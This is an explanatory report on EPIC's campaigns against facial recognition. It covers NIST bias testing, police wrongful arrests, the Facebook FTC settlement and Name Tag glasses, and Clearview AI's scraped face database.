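# EPIC's campaigns against facial recognition: Facebook, Clearview AI, police and airports

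## EPIC's call for a moratorium and the case for regulated use

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that has opposed facial recognition since at least 2011. It has no regulatory power, so it tries to influence the institutions that do. It files complaints with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), comments on proposed agency rules, organizes coalition letters, and submits amicus briefs, which advise courts in cases where EPIC is not a party. It also requests federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sues agencies that withhold them.

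The most important legal tools against companies are FTC enforcement and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The FTC enforces rules against unfair and deceptive practices across business generally, and it often settles cases with consent orders that bind a company for years and carry penalties for violations. BIPA requires companies to get consent before making a numerical template of someone's face, and it lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. Neither applies to police departments, so EPIC has to persuade legislators, local councils or the agencies themselves.

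### How a face search works

Face recognition software computes a set of numbers, called a face template, from a face in a photo. It compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score clears a threshold, the system declares that both photos show the same person. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, explains in *Face Recognition* (2026) that the system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy. Raising it reduces false matches, in which the system takes two different people for one, but increases missed matches. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), nobody should read the score as the probability that a match is correct.

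The same comparison serves two quite different jobs. Verification (one-to-one) checks a face against the single photo it is supposed to match, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification (one-to-many) searches a gallery of many faces for the person in a photo. The difference matters because every extra face in the gallery is another chance to be wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a system makes one false match per million comparisons:

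| Task | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| One face against one passport photo | 1 | 0.000001 |
| One face against the passengers on a 300-person flight | 300 | 0.0003 |
| One face against a gallery of 10 million | 10,000,000 | 10 |

Each row assumes that the person in the new photo is not in any of the photos on file, so any match is false. Real systems depart from this simple multiplication. Some search algorithms do not run millions of separate comparisons, and NIST has found that some keep their rate of false alarms steady as more photos are added. An operator can also raise the match threshold to reduce false matches, though the system will then miss more true ones.

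Police searches, though, have historically used no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photo is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and only a human investigation can clear them.

### What EPIC has asked for

EPIC targeted businesses first, urging the FTC in 2012 to suspend commercial use of facial recognition until privacy safeguards existed. Facebook's face tagging prompted the request. The FTC had held a public forum in December 2011 and received more than 80 comments. It did not impose a moratorium. Its staff instead recommended, as the FTC's *Facing Facts* (2012) summarized, that companies build in privacy from the design stage and keep the data reasonably secure.

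By 2019 EPIC was directing its demand at governments. That October, at the privacy commissioners' annual meeting in Tirana, Albania, EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, presented the *Declaration* (2019) of the Public Voice, a coalition through which EPIC gathers support abroad. The signatories urged countries to suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance, review existing systems and destroy unlawfully obtained data, study bias and other risks, and write legal rules before deployment resumed. They accepted that some techniques "enable authentication for the benefit of the user". They also noted that civil society groups had already asked for a moratorium in Madrid in 2009.

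EPIC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019) reported early support from more than 60 organizations. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the declaration, writing in *Public Voice Launches Petition for an International Moratorium on Using Facial Recognition* (2019) that countries would not "magically adopt this moratorium" but that dissent was worth registering. EPIC gave its own campaign that year the blunter name Ban Face Surveillance.

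In January 2020 EPIC drafted a letter to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that advises the president on privacy in counterterrorism. About 40 organizations signed it, according to Open MIC's *Coalition Urges U.S. Government to End Facial Recognition Programs*. News about Clearview AI, a company that sold police the ability to search photos taken from the web, prompted the letter. The groups asked the board to recommend suspending face recognition across the federal government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also signed, reported that the groups wanted a "blanket moratorium" and did not think improved accuracy would justify further deployment.

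EPIC was one of more than 40 groups that signed a letter to President Biden in February 2021. The letter's contact person worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The groups asked Biden to halt federal use of facial recognition, stop states and cities from spending federal money on it, and support a moratorium bill by Senator Ed Markey (Access Now, 2021). They wanted the halt to last "so long as bias pervades these systems" and Congress had not authorized specific uses with adequate safeguards.

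Four months later EPIC joined a statement on policing, New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021). Its signatories raised six concerns:

- Face recognition adds to the power of police over communities they already target, whatever its accuracy.
- It allows persistent tracking.
- It discourages protest and worship.
- Defendants often never learn that police used it, and so cannot challenge it.
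- Developers and police rely on photos that people never agreed to provide for the purpose.
- It misidentifies Black, Asian and Indigenous people more often.

Only the last concern is squarely about software error, though the complaint about defendants is partly about their inability to test for it.

### The Washington-area system

One police face-search system closed during these campaigns. Police agencies around Washington had shared the pilot, called the National Capital Region Facial Recognition Investigative Leads System, since 2017. Two committees of police chiefs and local managers had approved it in private. The public learned of the system in November 2020 from court documents, which showed that police had used it to identify a man they accused of assaulting an officer at a Black Lives Matter protest.

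EPIC sent records requests to three police departments that month. By late April 2021 it had received no decision on any of them. It led 24 other groups in a letter to the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments, which ran the pilot. In that letter EPIC (2021) cited *Washington Post* reporting that agencies had used the system more than 12,000 times since 2019 and that fourteen local and federal agencies had access. The groups wanted the council to halt the program or at least suspend it until the public had a say.

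Sixteen days later, Bean (2021), the council's executive director, told EPIC that the program would stop by July 1, explaining that the council had already been re-evaluating it in light of new legislation in Virginia. EPIC's announcement, headed "After EPIC-Led Coalition Letter", mentioned the Virginia law, which EPIC (2021) said required the state legislature's approval before police used the technology. By June EPIC was saying that its letter had "led to the shutdown". Bean's reply supports the weaker claim that the letter arrived during a review prompted by the law and may have hurried the decision, though the council did not say that it had.

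### Unequal errors

EPIC and its allies argue that facial recognition makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and that it is dangerous even when it makes no mistakes. People often treat these two arguments as one.

Most of the evidence for unequal error rates comes from NIST. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* reported that NIST's 2019 study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases, and infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) noted that none came from social media or surveillance video. The 2020 letter to the oversight board cited the study's starkest finding, that false matches were up to 100 times more likely for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

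Industry groups drew the opposite lesson from the same study. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, stressed in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* highlighted an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women. The association conceded that this was ten times the rate for white men, but said it was still "at or below one tenth of one percent."

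The think tank had a fair point, since the gap between good and bad algorithms was very wide. The trade association's reassurance holds for unlocking a phone but not for a large search. Based on the table above, a false match rate of 0.1% would produce an expected 10,000 false matches in a gallery of 10 million, unless somebody raises the threshold.

That study is now seven years old, and the software has improved a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that on NIST's tests as of March 30, 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed a true match about one time in 500, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million. It also reports higher error rates outside ideal conditions. In one-to-many searches, the system that did best on mugshots missed about one time in 30 when searching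 visa photos with a picture from a kiosk, roughly 18 times its error rate on mugshots. Grother said in June 2026 that face search "will succeed 100% of the time", given a leading recent algorithm, a person who is in the database, a reference photo that is not too old, and an unmanipulated image without serious quality problems. Twins, demographics and obscured faces remained caveats. A blurred still from a shop camera may fail several of those conditions.

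Differences between demographic groups also persist. In a December 2025 explainer, NIST described one algorithm that wrongly flagged East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and West African women about 19 times as often. Another kept every group within three times the rate for Eastern European women. These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery being searched, so they do not apply directly to a police database. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap is closer to 1.5 times in practice.

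NIST also uses a hypothetical example to show why small false match rates matter. In a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, an algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery returns a false match about one time in five. For such a man, it happens less than one time in a hundred, although men make up most of the gallery. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false match rates vary by group even in high-quality images, partly because developers train their algorithms on too few faces from some groups.

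The bias argument is weaker than it was in 2019 and depends more on which product a department buys. But the 2021 coalition argued that even unbiased software would affect Black and Brown people most, because police search for them more often and mugshot galleries hold more of them. It cited one police department that had used the technology on communities of color at up to 2.5 times their share of the population.

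### Anonymity in public

The second argument gets stronger as the software improves. EPIC (2020) told a House committee that control over disclosing one's identity "is an essential aspect of personal security and privacy." Officials ordinarily can't identify a stranger they pass on the street. But cameras already cover many streets, and by the coalition's count in 2021, at least 31 states let police search driver's license photos or request such searches. With accurate software, officials can match camera footage to those photos and learn who went to a rally, a clinic or a mosque. The groups told Biden that "even if the technology worked perfectly, it would facilitate the mass tracking" of people's movements.

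The coalition's best examples from the United States were of targeted searches. In 2015 Baltimore police ran face searches during protests over the death of Freddie Gray and arrested people with outstanding warrants directly from the crowd. Police in Washington, New York and Miami identified individual protesters in 2020. Facial recognition could also be used to track everyone all the time, but mostly had not been. The coalition noted, however, that major cities had piloted continuous scanning of live video. A critic could reply that searching for one suspect after a crime is very different from constant tracking. But the coalition held that the mere threat of being identified keeps people away from protests, and it noted that in most places police did not need evidence of a crime to run a search.

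### Investigative leads and wrongful arrests

Police departments mostly defend the technology by saying they do not arrest people on a match alone. Orlando's policy, which Right on Crime quotes, is typical. Under it, a result "shall only be considered as an investigative lead" and is not probable cause for arrest. Supporters can also cite figures from the Federation of American Scientists, which counts 2,878 arrests that followed face searches in the New York Police Department's first five years of use, and nearly 3,000 missing children whom police in New Delhi identified.

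Orlando also shows a weakness in the defense. Officers there ran a search that returned a decades-old mugshot of Beau Burgess, and they put him in a photo lineup. A hotel employee picked him out, and police arrested him in August 2025. The state attorney later dropped the case. Formally, the match was only a lead, and a witness had confirmed it. But a face search looks for people who resemble the suspect, so the witness was choosing between a computer-selected lookalike and fillers who looked less like the culprit. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* (Yu and Wessler) attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. For this reason, the ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler had already argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024) that officers who obey the warnings can still make matters worse.

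As of 2026, the ACLU had counted fourteen known wrongful arrests. The fourteenth person arrested was Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a camera image to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. Detectives compared the photos by eye and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether she could have been in Maryland, and did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant.

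Other tallies differ from the ACLU's count of fourteen. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine cases as of March 2026. AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* includes a Nebraska man who is not on the ACLU's list. He was arrested after a Kentucky detective allegedly relied on a false match. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, though several recent cases involve white people.

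The fourteen known false arrests are best read as a minimum. Nobody knows the true rate, because a case comes to light only if the defendant learns that police ran a search, and police often do not disclose it. Defenders of the technology called the first Detroit case an isolated mistake, and fourteen is a small number compared with thousands of arrests. A New York police spokesman disputed that the department had made any false arrests from matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, but public defenders at Legal Aid knew of a man whom police had identified that way in 2022 and who spent a month in detention before his case collapsed.

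The more careful opponents of a ban accept most of this but draw a different conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists argues that "governance of use is as important as improving the technology." It wants tests under realistic conditions, tools that signal when a result is unreliable, detailed protocols for officers, and restrictions where the harm outweighs the benefit. It considers human review insufficient because the software is often better than people at matching faces, and its errors tend to occur in hard cases, where people also struggle.

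This is a strong answer to the bias argument. Lineup rules and evidence requirements would probably have prevented several of the fourteen arrests, and they are a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the technology. They do not address the anonymity argument, because the federation puts mass surveillance outside its scope. Warrants would go further, since a judge would have to approve a search before police ran it. The coalition itself relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to track a phone's location for more than seven days. The coalition suggested that continuous face tracking could fail the same test. A warrant rule would still leave the cameras and galleries in place, and people who fear them would have to trust that the rule would stay in force and be followed.

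### Ban, moratorium or guardrails

EPIC has called for regulation, a moratorium and a ban, depending partly on the use. The 2019 signatories accepted rules for people unlocking a phone or logging in with their own face. EPIC went furthest on mass surveillance. In June 2021 it joined more than 175 groups and experts in calling for "an outright ban", with one-to-many identification as one of its main targets (EPIC, 2021). Its position on police use falls somewhere between these positions. The policing statement of the same month asked for "a ban or moratorium", but EPIC (2021) announced it under a headline about a ban.

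These policies are consistent with one another, but the reasons given for them are less so. A moratorium ends when its conditions are met, and the conditions in the letter to Biden were an end to bias and an act of Congress. But the same groups called mass tracking by a perfect system "intolerable in a free and open society". If they meant that, a fair algorithm and an act of Congress should not satisfy them unless the act also forbade the tracking. A moratorium is easier for a broad coalition to sign, because its members need not agree on what comes afterward. The signatories did not name in any of these letters a police use that they would accept once the conditions were met.

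### Police limits in 2026

Facial recognition rules in 2026 are a patchwork, and local bans have spread slowly. In early 2021 the coalition listed about fifteen municipal bans on government use. The ACLU now counts more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that ban police use outright.

Detroit regulates police use of facial recognition instead of banning it. Under the city's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020, police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based solely on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). This decline suggests that strict rules can sharply reduce use without a ban.

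State and local rules do not bind federal agencies, and local police do not always follow them. In 2022, New Orleans restricted face recognition to specific investigations after a crime had occurred. In May 2025, reports emerged that the city's officers had been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network. According to AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*, the alerts reportedly led to dozens of arrests.

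## Facebook's face tagging and the 2019 FTC settlement

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed names for faces in photos that users had just uploaded. The company computed face templates from photos in which people were already tagged, then compared new faces with them. Facebook turned the feature on by default and let users turn it off. EPIC's dispute with the company began over that choice in 2011 and has since moved on to camera glasses. For most of that time, they disagreed about whether leaving a default setting unchanged counts as agreeing to it.

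### EPIC's complaints of 2011 and 2018

EPIC and several consumer groups complained to the FTC in June 2011. According to EPIC's *In re Facebook and Facial Recognition (2018)*, they said Facebook had turned users' photos into "an image identification system under the sole control of Facebook" without users' knowledge or consent, and called this unfair and deceptive.

By that December the FTC had proposed a settlement with Facebook over other privacy promises. EPIC asked the FTC to add a term requiring the company to "cease creating facial recognition profiles without users' affirmative consent." EPIC thought the settlement's general ban on misrepresenting privacy already covered deceptive uses of face recognition, but it wanted the settlement to name the practice. The FTC finalized the consent order in 2012 without naming face recognition.

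EPIC therefore had to rely on the order's general terms. Part I barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information. Part II required clear notice and affirmative express consent, meaning agreement by a deliberate act, before Facebook shared a user's nonpublic information with third parties beyond what the user's settings allowed. Part IV required a privacy program.

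EPIC and its allies tried again in April 2018, after Facebook had expanded the technology. Facebook now scanned uploaded photos for untagged people and notified them if the photo's settings let them see it. It enrolled American users who had Tag Suggestions on. According to EPIC, Facebook had turned that setting on for everyone in 2013, so it was inferring consent to a new use from a setting most people had never chosen. Facebook did not offer the feature in Canada or Europe, where regulators were stricter.

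The coalition alleged that Facebook had violated Part I by misrepresenting how much control users had over their biometric data, and Part II by never asking for the required affirmative express consent.

Facebook replied that it had told users and that anyone could opt out. It had put a notice at the top of the news feed, but EPIC objected that the notice looked like an ordinary text box, had a "Go to Settings" button instead of an opt-out button, and disappeared when the user refreshed the page.

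An opt-out shows only that users had a chance to object. In Facebook's records, someone who read the notice and approved looked the same as someone who never saw it. There is still a case for Facebook's approach, since people accept defaults all the time and some would want to know that a stranger had posted their picture.

EPIC's Part II claim also had a weakness, because Part II applied when Facebook shared information with third parties, and scanning a photo on Facebook's own servers is not obviously sharing. EPIC argued that the feature disclosed people's identities to others, for instance when a stranger photographed someone in the background and Facebook then put the two in touch. That risk is real, but it fits the order less directly than the complaint about consent suggested.

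### What the government charged

The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Facebook on July 24, 2019, and filed a settlement the same day. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. Four of the six counts concerned outside app developers' access to user data, and another concerned phone numbers users had provided for security.

Only Count 5 of the complaint was about face recognition. According to the Justice Department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019), Facebook had implied to about 60 million users that they could "turn on" face recognition when it was already on by default. The misleading statement was in Facebook's updated data policy of April 2018, and it was wrong for users who still had the old Tag Suggestions setting.

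The government's face recognition charge in the 2019 settlement was narrower than EPIC's. The government alleged violations of Parts I and IV of the 2012 order, but not Part II. The face recognition charge, Count 5, rested on Part I's ban on misrepresentation. On the government's theory, Facebook's offense was to describe a default-on feature as though it were off. A company that plainly told users the feature was on and how to turn it off would have had a good defense to Count 5, though not to EPIC's complaint.

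EPIC deserves some of the credit for Count 5. In 2011 it took the view that the misrepresentation ban already covered face recognition, and the government later used that theory. But the FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after the news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, and before EPIC filed its complaint about faces. In 2019 Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, found that some users had never received Facebook's newer Face Recognition setting. That was closer to Count 5, which concerned people left on the old setting, than EPIC's argument about people Facebook had moved to the new feature. None of this shows which complaint persuaded the FTC's lawyers, so EPIC can fairly say that it put face tagging on the agency's agenda, but not that the agency adopted its case.

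No one can say how much of the $5 billion was for face recognition. The government tied its calculation for the whole case to about 900 million views of pages containing allegedly deceptive statements, which works out to about $5.56 a view.

### What the new order requires

The settlement replaced the 2012 order with one that lasts 20 years. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) finally named face recognition, in two places. Part VI required Facebook to stop creating face templates for certain users and to delete their existing ones within 90 days, unless it gave them a conspicuous separate notice and obtained their affirmative express consent. Part VII.E.5 requires the same notice and consent before the company uses or shares a template in ways that materially exceed what it told the user when it previously obtained consent.

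How much protection Part VI gives depends on the order's definitions. It applies in full to users who still had the Tag Suggestions setting when the order took effect, whom the order calls "Affected Facial Recognition Users". Facebook can't rely on these users' silence or on a paragraph in its privacy policy. For them, the FTC gave EPIC roughly what it had requested in 2011.

A user without that setting, perhaps because Facebook had already moved them to the newer one, gets no protection from Part VI. Part VII.E.5 still applies if Facebook wants to use an existing template in a materially new way. But it compares the new use with what Facebook disclosed when it "previously obtained" consent, so it is unclear how it applies to someone who never gave consent. The FTC could argue that any use exceeds what was disclosed if nothing was disclosed, while Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021,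 could argue that the clause was never triggered. Judge Timothy Kelly, who approved the settlement, summarized it as requiring specific consent before Facebook applied face recognition to a user's account, which is slightly more than the text requires.

The order gives less protection to a bystander with no account. It defines a "User" as an identified individual from whom the company obtained information in order to provide access to its products, and a face template as data used to predict whether a specific *User* appears in an image. Data computed from a bystander's face to identify that person is therefore not a face template under the order, and neither consent rule applies.

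The order gives bystanders some protection through its broader category of "Covered Information," which includes photos and biometric information about any individual consumer. Meta must not misrepresent how it handles that information, and it must write a privacy review before launching a product that uses biometrics. It can meet both requirements without asking bystanders anything.

Under Part VII.E.5, Meta may also use templates for fraud prevention, safety and security without new consent if it discloses these uses in its privacy policy or a similar document. Read literally, this exception limits only Part VII.E.5. Part VI has no equivalent, so the exception would not excuse making a new template for someone with the old Tag Suggestions setting.

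### EPIC's attempt to intervene

Two of the FTC's five commissioners had voted against the settlement, and EPIC wanted the court to reject it. Within days, EPIC filed a motion to join the case as a party. MediaPost's *Privacy Advocates Seek To Intervene In FTC Settlement With Facebook* quotes the motion as arguing that the deal was "neither procedurally or substantively fair". EPIC objected mainly to the release, in which the government gave up all claims that Facebook had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, along with all consumer-protection claims under the FTC Act that the agency knew about by then. EPIC said this would extinguish more than 26,000 complaints, including its own.

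The Justice Department replied that EPIC was trying "to place itself in the government's shoes", as MediaPost's *Facebook, Feds Oppose EPIC's Attempt To Intervene In $5B Privacy Settlement* reported. The department argued that courts defer to the government's decisions about settling its own cases, and that an outsider's wish for better terms was no reason to interfere.

Kelly ruled on April 23, 2020, in two opinions. The first, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*, held that EPIC lacked standing because it had not suffered the kind of injury required to take part. The FTC Act does not let private parties sue, and outsiders cannot enforce a government consent order unless the government explicitly agrees. EPIC had filed complaints and had the right to file more, but the government decided what to do with them.

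EPIC's best precedent was a case in which an animal rights group won standing to challenge the Department of Agriculture's refusal to apply its welfare rules to birds. Kelly said that case was different because the department had closed off complaints about birds entirely, whereas the FTC had accepted EPIC's complaints and settled them on terms EPIC disliked. He called the settlement "the ultimate redress" that the government had judged appropriate. EPIC also claimed that the FTC had to give the public 30 days to comment. Kelly found that the rule covered settlements of new administrative cases, not the reopening of an old one.

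The ruling also undercut EPIC's claim, in its account of its 2018 complaint, that the FTC had a "non-discretionary obligation" to enforce its orders and that EPIC could sue to make it do so. Kelly cited a 2012 decision, in a case EPIC had brought, which held that such enforcement was at the agency's discretion and that courts could not review it.

In the second opinion, available from Docket Alarm (2020), Kelly approved the settlement without much enthusiasm. He called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and said the case raised doubts about whether privacy law was adequate. But he had to decide only whether the deal was reasonable, not whether it was the best available. EPIC, which he had allowed to file an amicus brief, thought the penalty was too low and wanted Facebook to adopt a code of fair information practices or unwind its purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram. Kelly thought those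 were largely questions for Congress or the agencies that enforce the law.

On the release, he relied on the government's assurance that the FTC had reviewed the consumer complaints and knew of no violation that the settlement did not cover. The government also said that most of the complaints did not concern privacy, which makes EPIC's figure of 26,000 less alarming than it sounds. But the release also covered violations of the 2012 order that the government did not know about, and a review of complaints could not have ruled those out. It also ended EPIC's Part II claim before anyone had ruled on it. The new order required consent from some users in future, but no court decided whether Facebook's default had amounted to consent in the past.

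### Illinois, and the end of face tagging

Facebook users in Illinois had more leverage because BIPA let them sue the company themselves, and some had brought a class action, *Patel v. Facebook*. Facebook argued that they lacked standing because they had suffered no real harm. In December 2018, EPIC filed an amicus brief arguing that invading an interest protected by the statute was enough harm to sue. The federal appeals court in California let the case proceed in August 2019, holding that making a face template without consent invaded people's private affairs.

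Standing, the doctrine that defeated EPIC in Washington, did not stop the Illinois users, because their legislature had given them a legal interest of their own. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020, and raised the sum to $650 million after the trial judge questioned whether it was enough. EPIC had filed a brief supporting the winning side on standing, but the plaintiffs and their lawyers brought the case, and the result did not visibly depend on EPIC's brief. Texas, whose biometric law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over the same tagging feature.

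Facebook began to retire Tag Suggestions in September 2019, after announcing the FTC settlement but before the order took effect. The replacement setting stayed off unless users turned it on, both for new users and for people moving from Tag Suggestions. Part VI of the order covered only people who still had the old setting, so it may have had few left to protect by April 2020. It could still have influenced the switch, because Facebook already knew what the order would require.

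In November 2021 the company shut the whole system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules. EPIC announced the news under the headline "Facebook Abandons Facial Recognition System Long Targeted by EPIC". The headline was accurate, but readers could infer from it that EPIC's campaign caused the shutdown. The Illinois payment is at least as plausible an explanation.

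Facebook also disclosed that more than a third of its daily users had opted in to face recognition, which is the best available evidence on the original dispute. Facebook was right that many people wanted the feature. But if only about a third opted in when asked, the old default had greatly overstated consent, though some of the others may have ignored the question without objecting to the feature.

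### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

The FTC proposed tightening the 2020 order in May 2023, after finding fault with the company's privacy program. The changes would have barred Meta from profiting from minors' data and required users' affirmative consent for any future use of face recognition. The consent requirement would have closed the gap for users who had never had Tag Suggestions. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the move "a political stunt" and said it was based on old incidents that the company had disclosed and fixed itself.

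Meta also disputed the FTC's power to change a settlement without Meta's consent. Kelly dismissed its court challenge, and in January 2024 he refused to pause the FTC's proceeding during the appeal, finding that the "mammoth company" had not shown it would suffer harm, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*. At a hearing before the commissioners that November, transcribed by the FTC (2024), Meta's lawyer pointed out that the 2020 order, unlike the 2012 order, contained no explicit agreement to later modification. The commission then addressed Meta's objections in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, but the proposal does not appear to have produced a new order. In February 2026, EPIC still cited the April 2020 version as the one binding Meta.

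Meta returned to matching faces in October 2024, when it announced that it would compare faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of the celebrities they seemed to show. It also said it would let people recover locked accounts with a video selfie, and that it would delete the face data after each comparison. These uses resemble the fraud and security purposes that the 2020 order exempts from new consent. They are also much easier to defend than photo tagging, since the celebrity is usually a victim of the scam. But Meta enrolled public figures automatically and let them opt out.

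### Name Tag and the camera glasses

On February 13, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its Ray-Ban glasses, perhaps that year. The feature, known internally as Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reported that an internal document described a plan to release it first at a conference for the blind. The document also stated that the "dynamic political environment" would keep likely critics busy with other things.

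EPIC wrote to the FTC the same day, and to state enforcers including Colorado's attorney general, demanding that they keep the feature off the market. EPIC (2026) warned that the glasses would expose people to stalking and blackmail by wearers, and that Meta itself might track people even if it limited what wearers could see. EPIC also claimed likely violations of the FTC Act, children's privacy law and the 2020 order.

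The claim under the order is the weakest of these. EPIC argued that Meta could not avoid violating the order's ban on misrepresenting privacy once it had sold millions of easily hidden recognition devices. But the ban doesn't cover a very intrusive practice that the company describes accurately. The order's consent rules don't help strangers who have no account, for the reasons above. EPIC has a better argument under the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices, which covers substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Unlike a Facebook user, who could at least find the setting, someone walking past a pair of glasses has no setting to change.

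Senators who wrote to Meta about the plan conceded, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office, that face recognition might help blind and visually impaired people. A version that recognized only friends who had agreed to it would provide much of that benefit and raise far fewer objections, but it would still have to examine the faces of everyone else in view to rule them out.

At the end of March, EPIC joined 63 other groups in a letter organized by the Consumer Federation of America, and two weeks later it joined more than 70 in a letter led by the ACLU. In June, *WIRED* reported that code for face recognition was already in the companion app for Meta's smart glasses, on about 50 million phones. Meta said it was still only exploring the idea (Horne, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*).

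In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, the security researcher Buchodi (2026) described feeding a test photo to the app's code. The software found the face, computed a template of 2,048 numbers, searched an index on the phone and, on a match, displayed the notification "Person Recognized". But Buchodi had to trigger the process directly and found no evidence that it was active for ordinary users. The screen that the notification was meant to open was missing.

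Meta removed the code from its smart glasses app one day after the *WIRED* report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation declared victory, but a month later Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring several uses for face recognition in the glasses, including help for visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

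The most concrete official response has come from Texas, whose attorney general opened an investigation of the glasses on May 20, 2026. The investigation covers facial data and the recording light, which the attorney general's office says wearers can easily hide. According to Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey sent Meta a letter in late October that called the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave the company until November 25 to answer. The FTC, which is responsible for enforcing the 2020 order, does not appear to have replied publicly to EPIC.

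## Clearview AI and the use of photos taken from the web

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces, built from photos on public web pages. Facebook could cite a setting its users had not changed as evidence of consent, but most people in Clearview's database have never dealt with the company. Its dispute with EPIC therefore begins with the more basic question of whether putting a photo online permits a company to turn the face in it into a searchable template.

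### How the search works

A court brief that EPIC joined, Tech Justice Law Project's *Application to File and Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), describes the process. In outline:

1. Clearview's software copies photos that contain faces from websites, including Facebook, YouTube and Venmo.
2. It computes a template from each face and adds it to a database.
3. A customer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the software computes a template from that photo too.
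4. The software looks for similar templates and returns the matching photos, with links to the web pages they came from.

A template contains no name, but one of the links may lead to a profile listing the person's name, employer and friends.

Clearview's database has grown quickly. The company was advertising more than 3 billion images around May 2021 and later more than 10 billion, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. *Business Insider* gave a figure of 30 billion in an April 2023 headline. The National Law Review's account of a March 2025 court settlement gave more than 60 billion, although a federal contract six months later listed "50+ billion". These figures are for images, and many people appear more than once.

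A gallery this large needs a very strict match threshold. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 50 billion images would produce an average of 50,000 false matches.

Clearview found customers before most of the public had heard of it. BuzzFeed News identified 1,803 publicly funded agencies whose employees had used or tried the tool before February 2020, in many cases without the knowledge of the agency's leaders.

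### Clearview's case, and the answer from abroad

Clearview argues that it does with faces what other search engines do with words. The company says it merely sorts photos that anyone may look at and shows the results to police. Its lawyers say it "is not extracting information from which you can recreate someone's face", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court*. Consumer Watchdog reported that Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told Politico that Californians could opt out of future collection and stressed the technology's role in fighting online child sexual exploitation. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has credited commercial face searches with helping to identify several people involved in crimes against children.

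The comparison with search engines is hard to dismiss. An Alberta judge, Colin Feasby, ruled against Clearview in 2025 but found parts of the province's privacy law unconstitutional. He observed that the privacy commissioner had acted against Clearview but not against others who collect public information online, which suggested that some of this collection was harmless. A law that banned all such collection would apply to much more than face search.

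Even when anyone may look at a photo, Clearview changes what they can learn from it. Someone who knows a person's name can ordinarily find that person's picture, but Clearview lets a customer start with a stranger's face and find the name. Some people in the database did not choose to be there, since friends, employers and newspapers post photos of other people. An opt-out helps only those who know that the company exists.

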